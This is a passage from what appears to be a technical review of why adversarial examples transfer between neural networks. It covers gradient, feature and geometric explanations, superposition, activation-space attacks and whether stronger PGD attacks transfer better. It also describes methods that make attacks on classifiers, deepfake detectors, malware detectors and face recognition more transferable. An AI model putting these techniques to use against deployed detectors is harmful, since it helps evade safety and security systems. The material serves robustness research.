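In the first two rows, B is both the better source and the harder target, like the model with the more evenly spread gradient in the earlier L-infinity illustration. This prediction assumes that A's patterns are among B's, that the attack on B continues after B errs, and that the budget is large enough to reverse all five patterns. If the attack stops once B errs, it may leave A's patterns unchanged, as in the third row. An L-infinity budget can allow all five reversals if the patterns occupy different pixels, because it limits each pixel separately, whereas an L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels.

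Finally, the asymmetry depends on B adding up the evidence from its patterns. If B classified correctly only when every pattern was intact, reversing patterns 1 and 2 would fool it as well.

Transfer also depends on which patterns a model uses, not just how many. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models were better sources of transferable examples than ordinary models, and attributed this to their reliance on meaningful features that different models share. If only the number of fragile patterns mattered, they would be poor sources, because adversarial training discourages the use of those patterns.

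None of these studies directly tested whether the number or overlap of patterns predicts the direction of transfer. The closest evidence is one result from Waseda and colleagues' attack on two models at once, this time a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of new models on clean images.

| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes chosen for the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
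| Wrong classes chosen for the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

The new VGG-16 learned from both models' patterns, while the new ResNet-18 learned only from the original ResNet-18's. Two versions of the feature view lead to opposite predictions about which architecture is the better source. If VGG-16 uses all the patterns that ResNet-18 uses and more, then VGG-16 should be the better source, as in the illustration above. But if examples transfer best to architectures that can learn from them, as Ilyas and colleagues found, then ResNet-18 should be the better source, because VGG-16 can learn from ResNet-18's patterns but ResNet-18 can't learn from VGG-16's.

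The result is too unreliable to decide between them. The joint attack pushed the ResNet-18 towards a different class, so it favoured VGG-16 patterns that the ResNet-18 ignores. The 10.2% accuracy is also about what guessing would give, and could reflect a failed training run. On STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, a new ResNet-18 learned from the VGG-16's patterns almost as well as a new VGG-16 did (53.7% and 56.0%). A proper test would attack each model separately, train both architectures on each set of relabelled images, and compare the four accuracies with transfer in each direction.

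## The view that models share internal geometry

Two models can learn the same patterns from the same images and still store them differently. Each network turns an image into a representation, the vector of its internal activations, and computes the class scores from it. According to the third explanation of transfer, an attack exploits how a network arranges concepts in its representation, and it also fools a second network that arranges them similarly.

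### Seven concepts in two dimensions

Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the representation, and that the representation moves further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a network that stores seven concepts there must let their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well when few concepts are present at once. The overlap causes interference, which means that each concept also changes the scores of the others.

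For example, suppose a model represents seven concepts as directions spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. Each concept's score is the dot product of the representation with that concept's direction. Concept 1 is present at strength 1, the others are absent, and an attacker can change all seven strengths slightly, even to below zero.

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
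| Score before the attack | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Change in strength | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Score after the attack | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.22 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.57 | 0.19 |

Concept 2 now has the highest score, although its strength is only 0.06 and concept 1's is still 0.94. The largest changes are to concepts 3 and 7, which are neither the right answer nor the wrong one. The whole change has an L2 length of 0.24. With seven dimensions and no overlap, it would need a length of 0.71, and concept 2 would then be as strong as concept 1.

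If a second network has the same circle rotated by some angle, the same attack works equally well on it. But if its concepts go around the circle in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, the effects of the seven changes cancel and none of its scores change. Both networks store the same concepts, so whether the attack transfers depends only on how those concepts are arranged.

### The best attack on a small network

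Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each with a fixed chance of being zero. The list is split into groups of equal size, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing which group has the largest sum.

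The network squeezes the input x into a representation h with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class c:

h = W x

z_c = w_c · h

The column vᵢ of W is the direction in which input i moves the representation. To move the answer from class j to class k with a change δ of fixed L2 length, an attacker should raise z_k − z_j as much as possible. That difference rises by (w_k − w_j) · W δ, which is largest when

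δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_k − w_j), or for each input, δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

Each input therefore changes in proportion to its interference with the choice between the two classes. In the seven-concept illustration, this formula gives the second row of the table.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the changes that PGD found, using five networks of each size and 1,000 attacks on each network. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about 0 for random changes.

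In a linear network, the formula is the input gradient of the margin between the two classes, and PGD follows that gradient by design. The formula would match PGD's perturbations equally well in one without superposition, so the match is weak evidence about the role of superposition.

Three other experiments are better evidence that interference causes the vulnerability. When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes did not affect that class's inputs. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight.

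Gorton and Lewis found the same link in a toy network that stores up to 100 concepts in 20 dimensions and then reconstructs its input. Making the concepts rarer led the network to store more of them and generally made it easier to attack. But vulnerability dipped when the network stored concepts in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so it depends on how the concepts are arranged as well as how many are stored.

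*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy network to connect superposition with non-robust features. The network had 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones, which reduced superposition. The set-up partly guarantees this result, because the attack's budget was several times the largest value a weak input could take.

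### Correlated data and transfer between seeds

Training tends to place concepts that often occur together where they interfere least. Correlations in the data should therefore limit the possible arrangements and make separately trained networks more alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each input in one class was active at the same time as a partner input in another class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together and distant classes rarely were.

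For each kind of data, they trained networks from different random seeds and measured transfer for 25 pairs. To compare two arrangements, they calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlated the two lists of cosines. The similarity figures and the first set of transfer rates below are for seven classes in two dimensions and come from the 2025 version of the paper. The last column gives the transfer rates in the version for ICML 2026.

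| Correlation in the data | Similarity of geometry | Transfer, 2025 version | Transfer, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| All classes in a cycle | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

Shared patterns alone don't easily explain the first row. In the 2025 experiment, every network was more than 95% accurate and had to use the same group sums, yet attacks rarely transferred. Gradient alignment explains this result, because the arrangement of the directions determines the gradients in this network. Geometry helps explain why the gradients of separately trained networks align in some cases and not in others.

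The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of geometry, because the correlations also change the inputs. In the cyclic data, neighbouring classes are active together, so their sums are probably closer and the margins smaller, which would make any attack more likely to succeed. The table reports plain transfer success rather than relative transfer, which would show how much of the rise comes from easier targets.

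Larger networks show the same geometric pattern. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average similarity was 0.17 for independent data, 0.25 for paired classes and 0.80 for the cycle.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary image classifier stores, so Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes into superposition. In the 2025 version, they inserted a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 units just before the class scores of a vision transformer. They reported that attacks transferred more often between models trained from different seeds as the layer narrowed. But the narrower models were also easier to fool directly, and their clean accuracy fell from 81% to 54%, so weaker targets may explain part of the increase.

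The 2026 version covers four image datasets and three architectures. Its image experiments measure the structure of the attacks and how consistent the geometry is across seeds, but its appendices report no transfer rates between image models. One measure correlates an attack's profile across classes in the narrow layer with its profile in the input, excluding the original and target classes. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2/255, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. It fell from 0.80 to 0.33 for ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 for MLP-Mixer. Interference between class directions therefore accounts for much of an attack's structure when the layer is very narrow, but little when it has room for every class.

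Widening the layer did not make the vision transformer robust either:

| Units in the layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changed. The figures are also evidence against superposition among the class directions as the main cause. The network had ten units for ten classes, so this superposition was unnecessary, yet the network was still easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but the experiment did not vary it.

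The evidence on consistency is mixed too. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 from different seeds arranged the classes similarly, with cats next to dogs. Transformers pretrained on millions of other images before training on CIFAR-10 were nearly 100% accurate, and their classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from seed to seed. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the shared arrangement comes from the classes a network confuses, so it disappears when the network confuses none. If shared class geometry drives transfer, attacks should transfer less between the pretrained models. This would be a demanding test, because their common pretraining would favour transfer for other reasons.

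Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to reconstruct a representation from a small number of active concepts, to look for superposition in ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained models' representations more accurately, which suggests that those models have less superposition. In the last stage of the ResNet, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many concepts as clean images, while examples from the one-step attack FGSM activated only 1.02 times as many. This fits the idea that PGD exploits interference.

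Gorton and Lewis list transfer among the facts that superposition could explain, but they did not test that explanation. They also say they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from it.

### Attacks on images and attacks on activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether two networks need the same internal coordinates for an attack to transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. An ordinary PGD attack changes the image, but an attacker with access to the inside of a network can instead change the representation, which the remaining layers then process.

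Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first calculates a representation φ(x) and multiplies it by a vector of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x)

w′ = Qᵀ w

The second network's output is (Qᵀ w) · (Q⁻¹ φ(x)). The two matrices cancel, leaving w · φ(x), which is the first network's output. This holds for every input, including adversarial ones, so perturbing the image changes both networks' outputs by the same amount.

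Adding a change d to the representation changes the first network's output by w · d and the second's by w · (Q d). These output changes are equal only if Q preserves the product of w and d.

Gupta and colleagues then work out how much of the harm carries over when Q is a random rotation or reflection. Under an L2 budget, the best attack on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that reaches the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Q w. In H dimensions this share averages 0, and its typical size is

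average of |share| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

With 512 dimensions, the share is typically about 3.5%, and half the time the attack pushes the second network's output in the wrong direction. The chance that the share exceeds 20% in either direction is below 1 in 10,000.

To test the prediction, they trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They then looked for a single change that would make the models assign 20 images of one class to a chosen wrong class. They optimised the change against one, three, five or seven source models at a time, applying it either to the pixels or to the activations of one layer. Pixel changes worked on the other models almost as often as on the source models. Activation changes worked on the source models but rarely on the others. They occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much.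 Using more source models did not help.

The attack budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per pixel value or activation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about four times the usual 16/255, which may be why these targeted attacks transferred so well. Because a change of 0.25 to an activation is not comparable to a change of 0.25 to a pixel, it is better to compare results on the source and target models within each kind of attack. That comparison supports the prediction.

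Gupta and colleagues found that activation attacks can transfer between models whose representations are aligned. Among fine-tuned versions of one language model, the average cosine between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9, and activation attacks often transferred. Among independently developed language models, the average cosine was below 0.05, and the attacks almost never transferred. For vision-language models, text attacks transferred with success rates from 0% to 100%, while attacks on internal image representations transferred only when made at a stage where the models were sufficiently aligned.

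The proof also limits what "shared geometry" can mean for ordinary PGD attacks. Q can stretch some directions and shrink others instead of just rotating them. This changes the angles between concepts, but the two networks still respond identically to every image, so transfer doesn't require similar angles. It requires each input to have the same effect on each class score, which depends on the directions vᵢ and the weights w_c together. Stevinson and colleagues could compare the class directions alone because the two sets nearly coincided in their small networks, but they may not coincide in a large network.

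### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as "sufficient but not necessary" for adversarial vulnerability. Their counterexample is a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number P. The network learns to represent each number with sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which it stores at right angles to each other, without superposition. It reaches 100% accuracy, but PGD can still make it give wrong answers by distorting the sines and cosines.

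Networks trained from different seeds can learn the same task perfectly using different frequencies, and none of the attacks transferred between networks whose frequencies differed. This supports a broader version of the geometric view, in which transfer depends on two networks performing similar internal computations, whether or not they use superposition.

### Why shared geometry does not explain direction

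Stevinson and colleagues prove that if all the internal directions of one network are a rotation of another's, the same change to the input is the best attack on both. Their proof implies the stronger result that the two networks give identical scores for every input, as in Gupta and colleagues' example, so transfer success equals white-box success in both directions. Any asymmetry must therefore come from some difference other than a rotation.

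One possible explanation is that the two networks compress concepts unequally. Suppose network A again stores the seven concepts around a circle, while network B stores them in four dimensions. B's first two coordinates follow the same circle, the other two go around it twice as fast, and all four are divided by √2 so that each direction has length 1. Neighbouring concepts have a cosine of 0.20 in B, compared with 0.62 in A. As before, only concept 1 is present, and the attacker uses a full L2 budget of 0.5 to push the answer towards concept 2.

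| Attack made on | Tried on | Margin before | Fall in margin | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.38 | 0.81 | Yes |
| B | B | 0.80 | 0.84 | Yes |
| A | B | 0.80 | 0.41 | No |
| B | A | 0.38 | 0.39 | Yes |

The less compressed network is the better source. Both transferred attacks push their targets by almost the same amount, because the gradients have nearly equal lengths and their alignment of 0.49 is the same in both directions. The asymmetry comes from the smaller margins in A, the more compressed network. Its concepts are packed more tightly, which brings the scores of neighbours closer together, so a smaller push is enough to change its answer. If this carries over to real models, examples should transfer better from less compressed models to more compressed ones.

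No published experiment appears to have tested this by changing the compression of one model in a pair and measuring transfer in both directions. Stevinson and colleagues gave the two small networks in each pair the same dimensions and reported average transfer rates. Mamede and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between their deepfake detectors, but not how compressed the detectors' representations were.

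The usual measure of similarity between representations can't reveal a direction. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes a set of inputs and compares how similar each model finds every pair of them. If K and L are the two models' tables of dot products between representations, then

CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) · Tr(LL) )

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, gives the same score when the networks are swapped. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* calculated CKA scores for many pairs of convolutional networks, and all fell between 0.32 and 0.57. A decision tree predicted transfer success with more than 90% accuracy for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but the results varied across subsets of the data.

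*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) describes a directional measure. The researchers changed one image, within a budget of 16/255, until its representation in a source network resembled that of a different image. They then measured how similar the two images' representations were in a second network. Repeating this with the networks swapped would show whether geometry carries over better in one direction than the other. Comparing that difference with the asymmetry of ordinary PGD attacks would test the geometric view directly.

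Work on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights or units removed, offers only indirect evidence. A smaller network may also store fewer concepts, so it doesn't necessarily have more superposition. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found that removing filters during training gave networks a different feature space, which could protect them from universal attacks (single changes that fool a model on many images) made on other models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that examples made on an unpruned ResNet50 transferred about equally well to pruned and unpruned versions of other networks, but this comparison used only unpruned models as sources.

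## Whether a stronger attack on the source transfers better

All three explanations trace transfer to something the two models share, such as gradients, patterns or geometry. Running PGD for more steps usually raises the source's loss further, but the increase may come from what the models share or from quirks of the source. Some researchers hold that the later steps mostly exploit these quirks, which they call overfitting to the source, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. Others have found that more thorough attacks transfer better, or at least no worse.

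A stronger attack on the same source can transfer better to one model and worse to another. In a toy example, an attacker changes an image by u in one direction and by v in a perpendicular direction, with an L2 budget of 1. Models A, B and C all start with a margin of 2. A's margin falls by 3u + 4v², B's by 3u and C's by 4v². At the original image, A's gradient points entirely along u, so a one-step attack on A spends the whole budget there and fools B but not C. PGD with a random start also finds the v direction and ends at u = 0.375 and v = 0.93, which fools C but not B.

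| Attack made on A | Fall in A's margin | Fall in B's margin | Fall in C's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| PGD | 4.56 | 1.13 | 3.44 |

Both attacks fool A. Of the other two models, the one-step attack fools only B and PGD fools only C. The effect of PGD's extra steps on transfer depends on whether the target shares the weaknesses those steps exploit.

### Conflicting early results

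In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that multi-step attacks mostly transferred better than single-step ones. They cite a 2016 report by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well. Wu and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers, two each from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, using 5,000 images that all six classified correctly. With perturbations limited to 15 on the 0–255 brightness scale, I-FGSM with five steps of size 5 transferred better than one-step FGSM on 22 of the 30 ordered pairs of models.

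The eight exceptions were all attacks from a VGG to a ResNet or DenseNet. As in the illustration, the effect of the extra steps depended on the target. With VGG-13 as the source, they lowered transfer to ResNet-18 from 35.5% to 26.8% but raised transfer to VGG-16 from 58.8% to 90.7%. The VGGs were poor sources for the other two families, although they had been the best sources in Su and colleagues' table. Wu and colleagues used VGGs with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations and is not part of the original VGG design. Neither team tested whether this explains the difference.

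Extra steps did hurt transfer from a ResNet in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, and ten-step I-FGSM examples 36.5%. The small size of the I-FGSM steps may be partly responsible. Each step is 1.6, so a pixel that moves up eight times and down twice ends 9.6 from its original value, when the budget allows 16. With five steps of 5 and a budget of 15, a pixel that moves up four times and down once ends the full 15 away, unless the downward step comes last. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance (unless its gradient is zero or it hits black or white), so in the benchmark it usually changes the image more than I-FGSM does.

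Wu and colleagues' own figures don't follow a steady trend either. Transfer from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 was 19.1% with one step, 15.9% with five steps of size 5 and 24.1% with a hundred steps of size 1. They drew new images for each experiment, which may account for some of the difference, but the figures don't support a rule that each extra step makes transfer worse.

### Rough losses and diverging gradients

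Wu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to roughness in the source's loss. If the loss has many small bumps, the gradient at a single image mostly describes the nearest bump, which another model is unlikely to have. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image smooths out the bumps:

G(x) = average of g(x + ξ)

Here ξ is random noise, with a standard deviation of 15 brightness steps in these experiments. The averaged gradient aligned better with the target's gradient than the ordinary gradient did, both between two VGGs and from a DenseNet to a VGG. The alignment rose with the number of noisy copies.

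They then split a ResNet-34's gradient at one image into a part along G and a remainder perpendicular to G. A small change in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small change along G also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not. An attack can therefore succeed on its source by using a direction that hardly affects the target.

The roughness of the source's loss may matter even for a one-step attack. On MNIST, FGSM examples made on a network with no hidden layers fooled one with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues found that deeper networks were generally worse sources and said they could not fully explain why. One possible explanation is that the deeper networks have rougher losses, which would fit Demontis and colleagues' finding that models with unstable losses are poor sources.

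Two models' gradients can also drift apart during an attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, followed I-FGSM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few steps, the cosine between the two models' gradients tended to fall. They trace this partly to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the class scores is

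p − y

where p lists the model's class probabilities and y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The attack changes the source's probabilities more than the target's. The source's gradient then increasingly reflects the wrong classes that the source now favours, and following it widens the difference again.

To test this, the researchers replaced the source's p − y with the target's when computing each step, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. Transfer rose markedly, especially in the early steps. Copying the target's pattern of active and inactive units into the source's gradient calculation also increased transfer, and this helped slightly more towards the end.

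Drift weakens the effect of later steps on the target but does not by itself reverse it. If the cosine falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a small step of the same length still raises the target's loss, by about a third as much. To first order, a step lowers the target's loss only if the cosine becomes negative, or if the budget is already full and the step undoes an earlier change that was raising that loss. In the illustration, PGD lost its effect on B in the second way, by removing most of u to make room for v.

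### Beyond the source's first error

The white-box success rate measures how often the source gets an image wrong, not how badly. Once an attack fools the source on nearly every image, a stronger attack can barely raise that rate, but it can still change the loss and the margin. Suppose a two-class source has a margin of 3 on the clean image, and one attack lowers it to −0.1 while another lowers it to −5. Both attacks count as successes, although the loss is 0.74 after the first and 5.0 after the second.

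Suppose the target also starts with a margin of 3, and its margin falls by 60% as much as the source's. The first attack lowers the target's margin by 1.9 and fails, while the second lowers it by 4.8 and succeeds. Greater confidence in the wrong answer on the source can therefore help transfer. But if the second attack relied so heavily on quirks that the target's margin fell by only 30% as much as the source's, it would lower the target's margin by 2.4 and fail too.

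The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that white-box success is a poor predictor of transfer when it is close to 100%. These attacks all used ResNet-50 as the source, and the success rates include the models' errors on clean images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, which adds momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
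| RAP, which looks for flat regions of the loss | 99.9% | 87.8% | 23.8% |
| GRA, another gradient-based variant | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

GRA has the lowest white-box success of the five attacks and the highest success on ViT. RAP and I-FGSM are almost equally successful on the source but 51 points apart on VGG-16.

More steps let an attack follow the bends in the source's loss more closely. The budget limits how far the image can move, and a large budget, like those in Gupta and colleagues' tests, lets even a poorly aligned direction reach the target's boundary. Flatness means that the source's loss stays high at images near the one where the attack ends.

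To see why flatness could help, suppose the target's loss is the source's loss shifted sideways by 0.15. The source's loss has a sharp peak, where it equals 5 − 100d² at distance d from the top, and a broad peak, where it equals 4 − 4d². PGD's objective favors the sharp peak, where the source's loss reaches 5 instead of 4. But the target's loss is only 2.75 at the top of the source's sharp peak and 3.91 at the top of its broad one.

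Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe two ways of measuring flatness within a distance ξ of the adversarial image. Smaller values mean a flatter loss:

zeroth-order flatness = largest fall in the loss within distance ξ

first-order flatness = ξ · largest gradient length within distance ξ

They argue that an attack shouldn't rely on either measure alone, because the first can miss a sharp drop if ξ is too small, and the second can lead to a flat patch beside a sharp drop, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack therefore penalises a weighted sum of the two. But if ξ is an L2 distance and the attacker finds the true maxima, the second measure is never smaller than the first, because the steepest gradient limits how fast the loss can fall. The second measure could then miss only drops beyond ξ. In practice, attacks check just a few nearby points,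 so they can also miss drops within that distance.

### Evidence from 2026

Of four recent studies that bear on the dispute, only one found that a single-step attack transferred better. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a malware detector, a random forest of 200 decision trees that judges a program from 30 numerical features. Their source was a small neural network trained to copy the forest's answers. They compared single-step FGSM with ten-step PGD at eight L-infinity budgets, from 0.01 to 0.20 standard deviations of each feature. FGSM did better at every budget, with an average success rate of 36.6% against PGD's 30.7%. Its best result was 52.9% and PGD's was 45.2%. The researchers conclude that PGD overfits the source.

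Part of the gap has a simpler cause, which is that PGD's changes were on average 21.4% shorter in L2 length. PGD's changes at a budget of 0.10 were about as long as FGSM's at 0.075, and FGSM's lead falls from 9.2 points to 2.7 when those two are compared. But the same correction makes almost no difference at the largest budgets, where PGD at 0.20 and FGSM at 0.15 made changes of similar length and FGSM still led by 7.7 points. The type of target may also matter, because a decision tree changes its output only when a feature crosses a threshold. FGSM could therefore benefit from moving every feature the full distance, whether or not PGD overfits.

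The source results are also doubtful. Dividing the published success rates on the forest by the published transfer ratios gives a white-box success of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, yet the paper describes white-box success as rising with the budget. Without reliable source figures, the experiment can't show that PGD was the stronger attack on the source, and so can't show that PGD overfitted. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

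Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, 2026) found the opposite with five deepfake detectors they had trained on the same videos. The L-infinity budget was 9/255, and PGD took four steps of 4/255. FPBA, the third attack, also alters the frequencies in the image.

| Where the examples were tried | FGSM | FPBA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector | 71.7% | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| Other detectors | 56.5% | 59.9% | 89.8% |
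| Same detector, new dataset | 48.4% | 45.5% | 65.1% |
| Other detectors, new dataset | 49.2% | 51.5% | 66.7% |

PGD was the best attack in every row. It also kept 90% of its success on other detectors, compared with 79% for FGSM. FPBA partly supports the opposing view, because its lead over FGSM shrank from 14 points on the source to 3 on other detectors. PGD ran for only four steps, so these results don't show whether it would overfit after fifty or a hundred.

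Transfer between models does not explain the fall from 99.6% to about 66%. Serrano and colleagues changed the test images without retraining the detectors, and the 65.1% is for examples tested on the same detector used to make them. On the new images, PGD did no worse when the examples were tested on another detector.

Of the four studies, only *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps while keeping the rest of the attack the same. It tested seven face recognition models with DiffPrivate, which alters the compressed code from which an image generator produces the face, rather than applying PGD to the pixels. The attack aims to stop the model from matching the face to another photograph of the same person. The average ratio of success on other models to success on the source rose from 0.533 after 20 steps to 0.610 after 70, with small ups and downs in between.

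This is evidence that extra steps do no harm while an attack is still improving on its source, but it doesn't show much about what happens afterwards. In a separate test on one model, DiffPrivate's white-box success was only about 58% after 70 steps. The runs with a fixed number of steps continued even after the source had failed to match the face. In the main experiment, each attack stopped at that point, and the ratio was 0.43. Shapira and colleagues warn that the two settings are not directly comparable, but we would expect this difference if greater confidence on the source helps transfer.

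They also developed their own attack, BoundStyle, which makes broader changes such as ageing the face. On the same photographs and at the largest budgets, it was weaker against the source models, leaving them about 46% accurate compared with 35.5% for DiffPrivate, but its transfer ratio was 0.76. Transfer depended more on the kind of change than on white-box strength.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image classifiers on four medical datasets, and attacks that were stronger on the source did not appear to transfer better. The iterative attacks fooled their source models at least 97.7% of the time and FGSM fooled them 91.5% of the time, but all the single-source attacks, including FGSM, fooled other models 80.5% to 81.4% of the time.

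These rates may mostly reflect errors that the models would have made without an attack. Curl and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. Three of the datasets have five to nine classes, so guessing uniformly at random would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time. Success on other convolutional networks also stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. A test limited to images that the target first classified correctly could have given a very different result.

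### Momentum, altered inputs and several sources

Several methods raise transfer by averaging gradients, which tends to cancel the quirks and keep what the models share. Suppose a source gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length r at right angles to it. If the attacker averages n gradients with the same shared part and unrelated private parts, the cosine between the average and the shared part is about

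1 / √( 1 + r²/n )

With r = 3, this is 0.32 for one gradient, 0.60 for five and 0.83 for twenty.

Momentum averages over the steps of an attack. If vₜ is the accumulated direction, MI-FGSM uses

vₜ₊₁ = μ · vₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

in place of gₜ in the L-infinity PGD update.

With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally, so an irregularity in one step's gradient has less influence on the next update. But successive images are similar, so the parts of their gradients specific to the source model are correlated, and averaging helps less than the formula suggests.

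Input variation averages the gradient over altered copies of the image, such as noisy, resized or bordered ones. Changes that work only at exact pixel positions then tend to cancel out. Wu and colleagues compared 100 ordinary steps with five steps that each averaged 20 noisy gradients, so both attacks needed 100 gradient calculations. Averaging raised the transfer rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152. The noise must be strong enough to smooth out bumps in the loss surface without blurring away useful detail.

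Some quirks of a model appear in every altered copy of an image, so averaging them out requires attacking other models as well. When Wu and colleagues attacked three ResNets at once, adding noisy copies raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 43.0% to 75.5%, with success meaning that the correct class dropped out of the target's top five predictions. Averaging can't supply patterns that the source never learned. It barely improved transfer from LeNet, a small network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, to a ResNet-20 (from 30.8% to 31.7%).

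Averaging can also change the asymmetry. The table combines three of Wu and colleagues' experiments on DenseNet-121 and VGG-13.

| Attack | DenseNet to VGG | VGG to DenseNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47.6% | 19.1% | 28.5 points |
| I-FGSM, 5 steps | 58.7% | 15.9% | 42.8 points |
| I-FGSM, 100 smaller steps | 62.2% | 24.1% | 38.1 points |
| 5 steps with momentum | 68.7% | 28.4% | 40.3 points |
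| 5 steps with noisy copies | 80.3% | 44.7% | 35.6 points |
| 5 steps with both | 86.7% | 60.9% | 25.8 points |

Going from one step to five widened the gap by 14 points, and adding both kinds of averaging narrowed it by 17. The difference in log-odds also fell, from 2.0 to 1.4, so the narrowing is not just a result of rates approaching 100%. This suggests that some of the asymmetry under the plain attack came from overfitting to VGG-13 rather than from a fixed difference between the two models. DenseNet-121 was still the better source under every attack.

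### Low transfer and the target's robustness

If the result depends this much on the attack and the source, low transfer to a target does not show that the target is robust. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, separated the two using 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that all of them classified correctly. They used the attack on the source only to choose a direction, then moved the image in that direction until the target made an error. Their score compares the distance this took with the distances for two other attacks on the same target:

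score = (d_query − d_transfer) / (d_query − d_direct)

Each d is a distance summed over the images. The direct attack uses the target's gradients, while the query attack uses only the target's outputs, from up to 2,000 queries. A score of 1 means the transferred direction was as good as a direct attack, 0 means it was no better than the query attack, and a negative score means it was worse. For example, if the distances are 5 for the query attack, 3 for the transferred direction and 1 for the direct attack, the score is 0.5. A target that is twice as robust, with distances of 10, 6 and 2, gets the same score.

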